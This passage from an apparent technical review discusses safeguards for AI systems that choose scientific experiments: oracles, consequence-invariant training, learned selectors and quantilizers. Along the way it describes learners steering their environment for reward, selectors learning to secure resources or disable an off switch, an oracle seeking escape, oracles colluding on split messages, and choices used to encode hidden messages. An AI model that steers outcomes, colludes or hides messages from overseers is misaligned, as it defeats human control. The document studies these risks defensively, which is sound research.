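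Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. First, when selection happens only after several rounds, it can reward a learner for the delayed benefits of its earlier moves. Second, even if selection happens after every round, a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to receive a higher reward and survive.

To separate these explanations, they replaced population-based training with a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewarded the total over each interval. The new algorithm produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. They also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, without any outer selection. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, because its estimates mixed up the effect of the current move with that of the previous one. This happened only with special starting conditions,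 and otherwise it always learned to defect. Still, designing an algorithm to maximize only the present reward does not guarantee that it will do so.

The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Typically, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

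Among weak learners, selection caused less of this change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, and it caused more only when accuracy exceeded 60%. This suggests that a learner must predict fairly well before selection can exploit its influence, so a test on a weak predictor might miss the problem.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now to improve the next round, another learner gets the benefit. In both simple tests, this reduced steering almost to the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. It did not work in the news simulation, probably because the copies diverged and came to require different behaviour. Laboratories could similarly rotate predictors among themselves, but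 the method assumes that the copies do not influence one another, and laboratories influence one another by reading each other's results.

All these learners were tiny, and the one in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a LessWrong post by one of the researchers, suggests two ways to run the same test on a language model. Developers could describe the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. They could instead train the model on the game for immediate reward only. If the model failed the test after that training, the researcher would consider it fairly strong evidence that the model is malign.

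The post proposes these tests but reports no results, and it points out difficulties with both. A model might cooperate because it is imitating people, who plan ahead. It might also recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data. In the discussion, one reader doubted that anyone can yet distinguish a model's own behaviour from its imitation of a character. The reply suggested using an invented language so that the model could not copy familiar text.

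### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the incentive to steer even from an AI that seeks reward and has unlimited intelligence. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
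3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, answer), where S is the score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Manipulating readers cannot increase the oracle's reward, because the reward is settled before they see the answer. The best strategy is to state the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. All of this assumes the oracle cannot tamper with the automated scoring.

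To illustrate the design, the researchers trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a baseline profit, from 0 to 25, which it earned if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw the forecast, the profit became 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when the forecasts were hidden but not when people could read them. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network learned to predict 6, but the profit was 7.8 when people saw that forecast. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

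Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody will read it and people then do. This is a problem for an investor who wants to know next year's profit, but it may be what people need from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts, because the warning lets them prevent the harm. It also presents a variant in which erasures occur only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so real users can read every answer.

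Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead of a single number. The oracle gives the smallest set of answers that is consistent with every way of acting on it, so it doesn't have to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. For simple questions, this set is usually the interval between what would happen without a forecast and the stable point that repeated questioning would reach. For the company with a baseline of 6, the interval would run from 6 to 10.5.

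The counterfactual oracle is harder to use in a laboratory. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking it whether a medical treatment will work gives useful answers only if people test the treatment after an erasure. The laboratory would therefore have to choose some experiments without seeing the forecasts, much like the coin-toss rounds used to get honest forecasts within a single round.

After an erasure, people also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. This condition is hard to meet for questions that take years to resolve. If the laboratory asks whether regulators will approve the drug within ten years, it will probably consult many later predictors about the same drug before the outcome is known.

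### Fixing the dataset before training

In consequence-invariant training, Bengio and colleagues (2026) fix the dataset before a training run begins. If the predictor's answers later affect the world, developers may record what happened, but they can add those records only to the dataset for a later run. The method also bans rewarding the predictor for its effects, whether real or predicted. This ban applies to the error formula, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the predictor.

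The predictor also starts from random weights instead of an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that a random network has no coherent goals, since a persistent goal in a complex world requires many coordinated choices. The training target is an idealised scientist without preferences, so the main concern is goals the network might acquire during training.

Fornasiere and colleagues handle performative forecasts with hypothetical questions, such as how likely a trial would be to finish if the system's published forecast were 0.9. In the funding example, the correct reply is 0.8, so the scaffold would reject 0.9 even though that forecast has the lowest error. For a forecast of 0.767, the reply is also 0.767, so the scaffold can publish that number without making it false. They say that ensuring the predictor answers such questions accurately is an open problem.

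When several forecasts would each come true if made, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the scaffold choose by a rule that ignores the consequences, such as picking the least specific forecast about the future, instead of picking the least harmful one. Heitzig would rather remove the choice, because a capable system could learn to influence any rule for choosing.

### What shuffling the future rules out

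Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance mathematically, using a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every set of futures. A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling the futures in its questions this way doesn't change its answers. A training process is consequence-invariant if corresponding updates to a predictor and its relabelled version are equally likely.

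In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast of that step, as long as the forecast is between ¼ and ¾. Any forecast in this range is therefore correct once published, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor with the goal of moving the marker to position 5 could always forecast a 0.75 chance of a step towards it. Starting from 0, the marker would then reach position 5 after ten steps on average.

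Now swap left and right throughout the future. The two versions are equally probable in advance, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

P(right, from position z) = 1 − P(right, from position −z)

At position 0, the forecast has to be 0.5. If the forecast is 0.75 at position 3, it has to be 0.25 at position −3. A predictor that steers towards 5 from every position would forecast 0.75 at both, so it breaks the rule.

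Steering towards 0 is still possible, because the mirror image of 0 is 0. A predictor that forecasts 0.75 for every step towards the middle satisfies the equation. In a second example, the positions form a ring, and a random shift after deployment makes each one an equally likely starting point, so an invariant predictor can't favour any position. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this.

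The pacemaker trial and the urine test differ greatly in how predictable their results are, so a relabelling that preserves probabilities is unlikely to swap them. The shuffling condition may therefore not rule out a preference for predictable experiments, and the separate ban on training signals from deployment has to do so instead.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. They acknowledge that their requirement for the training process is strong and hard to check by observing a predictor's answers. They have also not fully established how that requirement relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences.

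### How rare a dangerous predictor must be

The central result of the 2026 paper, Theorem 5.26, concerns what a training run might produce by accident. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a named harmful event by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. The theorem groups predictors into bands according to their training error and states that at every step of training

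P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound follows from multiplying the two numbers for each band and averaging over the bands. The theorem assumes that C is finite and that training never produces a kind of predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start.

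The bound is useful only if C and R are both small enough, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They expect C to be modest because no training signal favours dangerous predictors. To argue that R is small, they consider a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before those users were seriously harmed. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

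This figure is only an illustration, and it is doubtful that the errors would be independent. A predictor that misunderstood one common kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and such a misunderstanding might be far more common than 10,000 independent errors. Researchers cannot compute R or C directly. They could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find them would not confirm the value.

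The overall safety argument also assumes that the exact posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, and it does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but some laboratory accidents can result from far fewer or smaller errors. When a rule chose among ten equally informative drugs, one underestimate of harm was enough to make it select a dose with twice the permitted risk. Predictors that make one such error are not rare, and the rule tends to choose the drug whose harm they underestimate.

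### Keeping the lineage with the most discoveries

The theorem covers a single training run, but a research programme has many. The laboratory trains a predictor, runs the experiments the predictor ranks highly, adds the results to the dataset and trains a successor. Retraining in this way does not alone restore the forbidden signal, because each predictor's dataset is fixed while it trains, so it cannot lower its error by influencing what the laboratory collects later.

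The situation changes if developers compare several lines of predictors and continue only those that produced the most discoveries. Suppose the laboratory studies many drugs, each with two equally likely theories of its mechanism, and counts a mechanism as discovered when the predictor gives one theory a probability of at least 95%. As in the A/B example, a trial favours the correct theory 90% of the time. An accurate predictor gives the favoured theory a probability of 90% after one trial, so the laboratory needs at least one more. If a predictor overstates the trial's reliability as 96%, the laboratory can announce a discovery after a single trial of each drug.

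| Predictor | Discoveries from 100 trials | Wrong discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | about 41 | fewer than 1 |
| Exaggerating | 100 | about 10 |

Counting discoveries therefore favours the exaggerating line, even though each of its training runs used fixed data and nobody wanted false results. If one design in 1,000 exaggerates like this and selection doubles its odds in each generation, about half of the surviving designs will exaggerate after ten generations. The line then behaves as though it aimed at a high count of discoveries, because of how the developers chose which designs to keep. A pattern as rare as 10^−20,000 would need more than 66,000 generations to become common at this rate, so the main danger comes from simple tendencies that are already fairly common.

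Selection can only spread what successors inherit. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the winning learners passed on their weights. A Scientist AI predictor starts each run from random weights, so a harmful pattern in the old weights would disappear unless the new run recreated it. A successor would still inherit the dataset, the prior and many design decisions, any of which could cause exaggeration. The 2020 experiments are therefore a warning about this kind of selection, but they do not measure how strong it would be in a Scientist AI.

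In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues describe consequence-invariant training as excluding any process in which deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors. In principle, this rules out keeping the line of predictors with the most discoveries. But their formal requirement covers only the error formula, the updates and the choice of saved versions within one training process, and the theorem does not cover selection between processes. They also exclude from their scope cases where someone engineers the prior or the data collection to steer the predictor towards harm. They think selecting data this way would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident. Repeated selection for discoveries makes an accident more plausible, because it can favour a biased prior or dataset without anyone designing one.

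Developers could instead compare the lines on the same fixed data, as they have to do with saved versions. On past trials of drugs whose mechanisms are already known, the honest predictor has an average log score of −0.33 per result and the exaggerating one −0.36, so the honest one does better. But those trials also came from earlier choices. If the records contain only urine tests, developers can't use them to detect a false forecast for the pacemaker trial. The comparison therefore needs some experiments that people picked at random or for reasons unrelated to any of the competing predictors.

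Pooling the results would also help. If every line trains on the experiments of all the others, none gains an advantage over the others by steering its own laboratory towards convenient data. This resembles context swapping and has a similar weakness if the laboratories study different problems and so need different predictors.

The training runs also have to be separate in practice. Bengio and colleagues warn that training a predictor on feedback from its own deployment would fall outside their argument and bring back the pressure they want to exclude. A laboratory comes close to doing this if it updates the same weights after every experiment and keeps the versions that seem to work best. Krueger and colleagues noted in 2020 that developers often hide such incentives by training offline, but that this protection fails easily if developers don't know which later changes would reveal the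 incentives.

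## Replacing the fixed rule with a learned one

A rule that picks the most informative experiment can be written in one line, but running it can require a great deal of computation. If an experiment has ten settings with ten possible values each, there are ten billion candidates, and scoring them all at a thousandth of a second each would take almost four months.

Delay is a particular problem when each choice depends on the previous result. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) give the example of an opinion survey that adapts its questions to earlier answers. After every answer, the standard method has to update the probabilities of the theories and then search for the question with the highest expected information gain while the respondent waits. Foster and colleagues instead trained a network in advance to pick the next question in milliseconds.

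No single formula works best on every problem, either. *FunBO* (Aglietti, Ktena and colleagues, 2024) notes that standard acquisition functions, such as expected improvement, perform significantly differently from one problem to another, so people choose among them case by case. A learned rule could draw on experience with similar problems. Some learned rules only compute a known formula faster, while others learn a strategy of their own for a whole series of experiments.

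### The generator in the Scientist AI plan

Bengio and colleagues proposed a learned selector themselves in 2025. Their plan uses two networks, one that estimates the information gain of an experiment and one that generates experiments. Each training example for the estimator takes three steps:

1. The current generator proposes an experiment, with some extra randomness so that it explores.
2. The system draws a relevant theory at random, according to the theories' current probabilities.
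3. The system draws a result at random from the predictor's forecast for that experiment, on the assumption that the theory is true.

The estimator then learns to output

log [ P(result, if the theory is true) / P(result) ]

For the pacemaker trial, the targets are the same gains and losses as in Bernardo's utility. Without anyone running the trial, a network that minimises its squared error learns to predict their average, which is the trial's expected information gain of 0.53 bits.

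The generator is a GFlowNet (generative flow network), which builds an experiment step by step, for example by choosing the animal, then the drug, then the dose. Training adjusts the probability of each step until the generator produces the more informative experiments more often. If an experiment's probability is proportional to its estimated gain, the generator draws the pacemaker trial 95% of the time, the comparison of old and young mice 5% of the time, and the urine test never.

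Sampling experiments in proportion to their gain works poorly when the set is very large. If one experiment in a million would give 1 bit and the others 0.01 bits each, the generator would draw the best one about once in 10,000 attempts. Using the fourth power of the gain would raise its chance to 99%. The 2025 plan requires only that the probability increase with the gain, so people would have to choose the power. With a high power, the generator would almost always choose the top-scoring experiment, and so would tend to choose extreme doses.

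Training the generator can also exploit a weakness in the estimator. The target combines two probabilities from the predictor, the chance of a result under a theory and its overall chance, and a real predictor's probabilities may be inconsistent. Suppose the predictor gives the urine test a 50% chance of a positive result under either theory, but 5% when no theory is specified. The average target is then 1.2 bits instead of 0. Such inconsistencies can only raise the average, because it equals the true gain plus the divergence between the overall probabilities implied by the theories and those the predictor gives directly, which is never negative. Training would therefore favour experiments for which the predictor's probabilities are inconsistent, and here the generator would draw the urine test 68% of the time. A simple check would catch this case, since no experiment can yield more than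 1 bit about two equally likely theories.

Bengio and colleagues present this as a proposal and give no experimental results for it. They also present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning agents, although the generator learns from a reward. Unlike an ordinary agent's reward, this one comes from the predictor's simulated results, so the generator can't raise it by proposing something that changes a laboratory. The reward also covers only one experiment at a time, so stockpiling mice for later experiments or staying switched on wouldn't raise it either.

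### Formulas that a language model writes

A learned rule need not be a network. FunBO, the system that Aglietti and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, searches for acquisition functions in the form of short computer programs. It gives a language model two earlier programs, ordered by score, and asks for a better one. It discards programs that do not run and tests the others on complete searches for the minimum of several mathematical functions. Each search receives the score

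(1 − remaining gap / initial gap) + (1 − trials used / trials allowed)

where the gap is the distance between the best value found and the true minimum. With 30 trials allowed, a program that closes 90% of the gap without reaching the minimum scores 0.9. One that reaches the minimum after 12 trials scores 1.6.

In one experiment, Aglietti and colleagues trained on three functions of one variable and used a fourth to choose among the best programs. They then tested the chosen program on nine very different functions with up to six variables, where it converged quickly and accurately. On one function with many local minima, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound got stuck after a few trials, while the chosen program kept exploring and found the true minimum.

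People can see why by reading the program, which combines the two standard formulas and rewards uncertainty by adding a term, β × standard deviation. With β at 0, it reduces to expected improvement. An auditor can see that the rule explores more than usual, but can't tell from the code whether this will suit the next problem. The programs also varied widely in quality, and it took several runs to find one that worked across different kinds of function. A person who keeps the best run is therefore also part of the selection process.

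### Networks that learn from results

MetaBO, from Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues' *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization* (2019), replaces the formula with a neural network. It keeps the usual statistical model, which gives a mean and an uncertainty for every possible experiment. The network scores each experiment using these two numbers, the experiment's settings, the number of trials so far and the total budget. The network has four layers of 200 units and more than 120,000 weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights after each simulated search, and the reward at each trial is minus the gap between the best result so far and the best possible one.

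In a small test of this reward, each function has a wide bump at 0.2 and a narrow peak between 0.6 and 0.9. The bump's height h varies between functions, and the peak is always at position h. The function's value at 0.2 is h − 1, so a reading of −0.3 there means that h is 0.7 and the second trial can go straight to the peak. The network learned this strategy even though its reward depended only on finding good results, because using the first trial to gather information led to good results later.

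The researchers also tested MetaBO on a real machine, where it had to find four controller settings that let a motorised arm balance a rod upright for five seconds. They trained the network on a simulation that left out friction and varied the machine's masses and lengths from 75% to 125% of their measured values. In ten runs on the real machine, the network consistently found working settings in fewer than ten trials. Expected improvement and two versions of an earlier transfer method did not reliably find any within 25 trials. Controllers that exceeded the motor's voltage limit received a penalty, so this safety limit was one factor in the score and not a ban.

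Volpp and colleagues then changed the simulated machine's masses and lengths. The network coped better with heavier, longer versions than with lighter, shorter ones. At 70% of the measured values or less, it no longer reached the target within 30 trials. Light, short rods move faster and are harder to balance, which probably accounts for part of the failure.

The network did better per trial but took more computing time. A search with 30 trials took it between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds, while expected improvement took less than 0.2. It is also unclear how much the network's unreadable weights add. Aglietti and colleagues compared FunBO with MetaBO on variations of three standard functions, and FunBO's programs did about as well as the network or better. After both methods had trained on functions of three variables, FunBO's program did better than the network on random functions of four. These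 were small mathematical problems, but the results suggest that a laboratory can sometimes get the benefits of a learned rule and still be able to read it.

### Policies that plan a whole series

Foster and colleagues' method, Deep Adaptive Design, learns a policy for a whole series of experiments. They illustrate the value of planning with the task of dividing a line into three equal pieces with two cuts. A rule that optimizes one cut at a time makes the first cut in the middle, so the best it can achieve is pieces of ½, ¼ and ¼. Planning both cuts together puts them at ⅓ and ⅔.

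Training takes place in simulation. The program draws a true theory, the policy picks an experiment, the program draws a result, and this repeats until the series ends. Foster and colleagues prove that the total expected information gain of the series is the sum of the gains at each step. It equals the average of

log [ P(all results, if the true theory holds) / P(all results) ]

The denominator takes too much compute to calculate exactly, so an average over the true theory and L others drawn at random replaces it. The resulting score cannot exceed log(L + 1). With 1,023 other theories, the score is at most 10 bits, even if the policy learns more than that.

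The trained policy chooses the next experiment directly from past results, without calculating any probabilities of theories. People can see what it picks but have no intermediate numbers to check. In the Scientist AI, they could at least query the predictor for the probabilities behind a choice.

Training can also leave open which rule the policy learns. Suppose developers train a policy only on simulated drugs whose effects are proportional to the dose. The highest dose is then always the most informative, so "maximise information" and "pick the highest dose" earn the same reward. If the laboratory moves on to a drug with an S-shaped response, moderate doses score highest on the formula for information gain, but a policy that had learned to pick the highest dose would keep doing so. Bengio and colleagues discussed this general problem, which they called goal misgeneralisation, in 2025.

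### One network that predicts and selects

ALINE (Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains the predictor and the selector together. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends it in a system called IMBUE. Both systems use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with one output for probabilities and another for the next experiment. The selector's reward after each experiment is the increase in the log probability that the predictor assigns to the truth. The program can calculate this because it sampled the truth itself.

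This reward is again Bernardo's utility. Hiding a difficult experiment would not help the selector, because the reward depends on finding the true theory, not on predicting the result of the chosen experiment. The training formula weights each choice by the reward from its own round, so it encourages planning less directly than Deep Adaptive Design does.

Zhao and colleagues also treat the probabilities as fixed when they train the selector, so it cannot raise its reward by altering them. However, the selector's choices and the probabilities both depend on the same transformer, which is trained on both objectives at once, so the reward for choosing experiments still helps shape the weights behind the probabilities. A Scientist AI built this way would no longer cleanly separate a predictor without a reward from a selector with one.

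Their tests show how badly a learned policy can do with unfamiliar inputs. Each method had to work out a person's preferences from ten comparisons, each between two baskets of goods, and was tested on 2,000 simulated series of these comparisons. In some tests, the methods also received data from five earlier respondents, who were either similar to the current one or unrelated. The table gives a lower bound on the information gained, where higher is better. The reinforcement learning policy is a 2022 method by Blau and colleagues that, unlike Deep Adaptive Design, does not need a simulator with smooth, differentiable outputs.

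| Method | No extra data | Data from similar people | Data from unrelated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 9.05 | – | – |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 11.52 | 5.16 | 5.40 |
| Reinforcement learning policy | 14.34 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| ALINE | 13.37 | 13.07 | 10.16 |
| IMBUE | 13.46 | 13.93 | 13.14 |

With extra data from other people, the policy that had previously done best did worst, and both it and Deep Adaptive Design fell far below random questions. Data from similar people hurt performance about as much as data from unrelated people, so the cause was the unfamiliar form of the input, not misleading content. These policies were not designed to accept such data. If a separate predictor supplied probabilities to a fixed formula, relevant data would change the probabilities and the formula would work as before.

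IMBUE held up because its training had included extra data, 70% relevant and 30% irrelevant. It also has a filter that drops earlier respondents whose data conflict with the current respondent's answers, and people can see which ones it dropped. The filter added little protection, since the score with unrelated data was still 12.97 without it. In a more realistic test, the systems estimated how well a person detects faint stimuli. Without extra data, IMBUE was about as accurate as two established hand-designed methods.

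### Language models that propose experiments

A general-purpose language model can propose experiments without any training on experimental design. Its training rewarded it for predicting text and later for giving answers that people preferred, and neither reward measures how informative an experiment is. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers converged on similar ideas. They suspect that preference training is a cause, since earlier work had shown that it narrows the range of a model's answers, although shared training data could also contribute. Adding a second model as a critic does not widen the range, because the critic only reorders ideas the first model has produced.

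Bisht and colleagues also point out that published papers leave out most failed experiments. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did. Because of this gap in the literature, a language model used to select experiments may keep proposing ones that several laboratories have already tried and dropped without publishing the results.

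Individual proposals can still be good, as Co-Scientist's choice of drugs for liver scarring was. A language model can also explain its proposal in plain words, but the explanation need not describe what produced it. The kinds of learned rule compare as follows:

| Learned rule | What training rewarded | How far ahead the reward looks | What people can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator in the 2025 plan | Estimated information gain | One experiment | The formula for the reward, and an exact score for any single proposal |
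| FunBO | Finding the minimum in few trials | A whole search | The complete rule |
| MetaBO | A small gap to the best possible result | A whole search | The statistical model's numbers, but not the reason for a score |
| Deep Adaptive Design | Total information gain | A whole series | Only the choices |
| ALINE and IMBUE | A rise in the probability of the truth | Mainly one experiment | The probabilities and, in IMBUE, which data the filter dropped |
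| Language model | Predicting text, then pleasing people | No set horizon | A stated reason, which may be wrong |

### What counts as success for a selector

Bengio and colleagues (2026) require a trained component that selects tool calls to succeed by improving the predictor's training objective, not by its effects in the world. This condition is hard to apply to real experiments because the objective refers to one fixed dataset.

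Taken literally, the condition would discourage useful experiments. After a positive pacemaker trial, the predictor should raise its probability for theory A from 0.5 to 0.9, but 0.9 is an error when measured against the old dataset. A selector trained on this measure would learn to avoid any experiment that might change the predictor's answer.

The laboratory could instead reward the selector for expected improvement in knowledge, as the 2025 plan does. The predictor can learn to forecast an experiment's results from the records of past tool use in its dataset, and the selector can train on those forecasts without affecting anything real. In a simulation like Foster and colleagues', the selector cannot improve prediction by making the world easier to predict, because the program fixes the true theory before the selector's first choice and no experiment can change it. However, the reward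 is only as accurate as the forecasts, and a selector may learn to choose experiments whose forecasts are wrong.

A third possibility is to reward real improvement. After each experiment, developers would train a new predictor and measure how much better it forecasts. Suppose half of the mice in a colony respond to the drug and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. The best forecast is 0.5, with an average log score of −0.69. The selector can choose between two projects:

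- A study of a genetic marker, which turns out to predict the response with 80% accuracy, improves the score to −0.50.
- An inbred strain, in which 99% of the mice respond, replaces the colony and improves the score to −0.06.

A selector rewarded for better forecasts of next month's mice would choose the inbred strain. An auditor might not object, since laboratories often standardise their animals for good reasons. But the forecasts would have improved because the mice had changed, and the laboratory would have learned nothing about why mice differ. The condition should exclude this kind of success.

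Testing the new predictor on older records distinguishes the two. If the laboratory has kept blood samples from earlier mice, the marker improves the forecasts for those mice by 0.19, while the new strain does not improve them. But new kinds of experiment get little credit under this test. If no earlier mouse had a pacemaker, the pacemaker trial might not improve any forecasts about the old mice, however much it revealed about the drug.

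Longer horizons make it harder to keep the effects of a selector's choices out of its reward. MetaBO's network learned to gather information because information led to better results later. A selector rewarded for a year of improving forecasts could learn to secure mice, funding or its own continued operation in the same way, if its training offered chances to do so. A network trained on the same reward as the fixed planning rule could also disable the off switch, but nobody could check that choice by recomputing the sums behind it, as they could with the rule.

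Developers can avoid much of this by training the selector in a simulation that contains only experiments and results, then freezing its weights before it chooses real experiments. The selector may still fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the survey policies did, but no reward from the laboratory would push it toward a particular kind of failure. Developers lose that protection if they keep updating the selector on its own real experiments. In a system like ALINE, those updates would also train the predictor on the consequences of the selector's choices, which Bengio and colleagues exclude from their 2026 safety argument.

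A network with 120,000 weights is also hardly the explicit, audited criterion that they require of the scaffold, even if its reward is. A laboratory could meet the requirement more convincingly by having the generator draw a shortlist and then ranking it with the exact formula. In the example where the generator wrongly favours the urine test, ten draws would still include the pacemaker trial 97% of the time. The formula would then rank the trial first, because it calculates the overall chance of each result from the predictor's answers for each theory and so avoids the inconsistent answer. However, the formula cannot rank an experiment that the generator never draws.

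## Candidate lists written by people

People can write the candidate set themselves instead of relying on a generator, and the system can then run only the experiments on their list. The list restricts what Bengio and colleagues (2025) call affordances, the actions open to a system. This restriction holds for both fixed and learned rules, and even if the predictor has picked up a goal that nobody noticed.

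### How much a choice can carry

Specifying one of n candidates takes log₂ n bits. That is about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates, and about 500 bits for 50 rounds of such choices.

A single choice can do no more harm than the worst experiment on the list. A person who spends a minute on each of the 1,000 candidates can check them all in about 17 hours. Fifty choices in a row allow 10¹⁵⁰ different sequences, too many for anyone to check. Each choice carries about 10 bits, so fifty choices carry about 500. Since a letter of the alphabet takes five bits, the choices could also spell out a 100-letter message to anyone who knew the code.

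The number of bits in a choice depends on how many options there are, regardless of how harmful they are. Choosing between two experiments takes only 1 bit, but the choice can be disastrous if one of them would release a dangerous virus. A short list is useful because people can check every experiment on it, but it gives little protection if they don't.

Sequences matter because experiments can interact. A compound that is harmless alone may kill a mouse that received a different compound the week before. The 1,000 candidates form 499,500 pairs, and checking them at a minute per pair would take about four years of full-time work. If ten of those pairs are dangerous, a rule that picks 50 different experiments at random has about a 2% chance of running both experiments in at least one dangerous pair. A system trying to produce a dangerous pair could do it in two rounds. Using new mice and clean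 equipment each time prevents many of these interactions, which makes checking the candidates one at a time more reasonable.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a low-bandwidth oracle in 2017, along with a counterfactual oracle that learns only from answers nobody reads. They assume that the low-bandwidth oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would get people to release it. People therefore write a list L of answers they consider safe, and the oracle can only return one of them. The shortest useful list contains "yes" and "no". For more general questions, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

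Besides the list, the oracle's reward has to be episodic, meaning it depends only on the next answer and not on the state of the world many questions later. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together.

The same problem arises with several oracles. In one example, people trust messages of up to 5 bits, enough for 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can verify the first half and reward the first oracle before running the second. If they can only verify the complete answer, the two oracles have an incentive to cooperate on a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that a list L may contain only safe answers even if L × L, the set of all pairs of those answers, includes unsafe ones.

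A rule that scores one experiment at a time meets the episodic condition, unlike the rule that planned three steps ahead and disabled its off switch. Even if people omit disabling the switch from the candidate list, a longer plan might combine permitted experiments that together disable it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also discuss a case close to choosing experiments, in which people give the oracle a list of research projects and ask which is most likely to succeed. If they fund only the project it names, they have nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice turned out. A Scientist AI predictor could not be trained this way, because the reward depends on what happens in the world. But a laboratory could still use the comparison to test whether its selection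 rule works better than picking at random, as long as it never uses the result as a reward in training the predictor.

Each list limits only one system. According to *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), building one oracle would suggest that others could exist. Two laboratories with separate oracles could each approve a harmless half of a dangerous procedure without either seeing the whole procedure on its list.

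### Quantilizers

A list either allows an experiment or forbids it. A softer limit makes an experiment less likely to run if people would rarely propose it. Jessica Taylor developed this idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky had criticised. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantilizer. Applied to experiments, it works as follows:

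1. Start with the experiments that people would propose, each weighted by how likely they are to propose it.
2. Rank the experiments by a score, such as expected information gain.
3. Pick one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative weights.

With 1,000 equally weighted proposals and a q of 0.01, the quantilizer picks one of the ten best.

The limit on harm follows from the third step. Let γ(a) be the chance that people would propose experiment a, and let c(a) be its harm, which is never negative. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies each remaining chance by 1/q. No experiment's chance can therefore exceed γ(a)/q, and

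expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The sum is the expected harm of running a typical human proposal. If that proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the limits are:

| Fraction q | Strength of selection, log₂(1/q) | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any proposal) | 0 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
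| 0.001 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 |

Each bit of selection can at most double the risk. The risk reaches its limit only if every disastrous proposal scores in the top fraction, and it stays at one in a million if harm is unrelated to the score. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher.

The last row also describes a rule that always picks the best of 1,000 human proposals. If each proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the chance that any of them is disastrous is at most one in a thousand, and the chance that the rule picks a disastrous one can be no higher.

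A quantilizer can still favour extreme doses, but only those that people would propose. If the share of proposals above dose x is e⁻ˣ, the top 1% are doses above 4.6 and average 5.6, however far the permitted range extends. Similarly, people would seldom propose handing the laboratory over to a more powerful AI agent, so a quantilizer would seldom choose that.

The cap limits brilliant experiments as much as terrible ones. If a particular ingenious trial makes up only one in 10,000 proposals, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 runs it at most 1% of the time, however high it scores.

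### What the quantilizer's guarantee assumes

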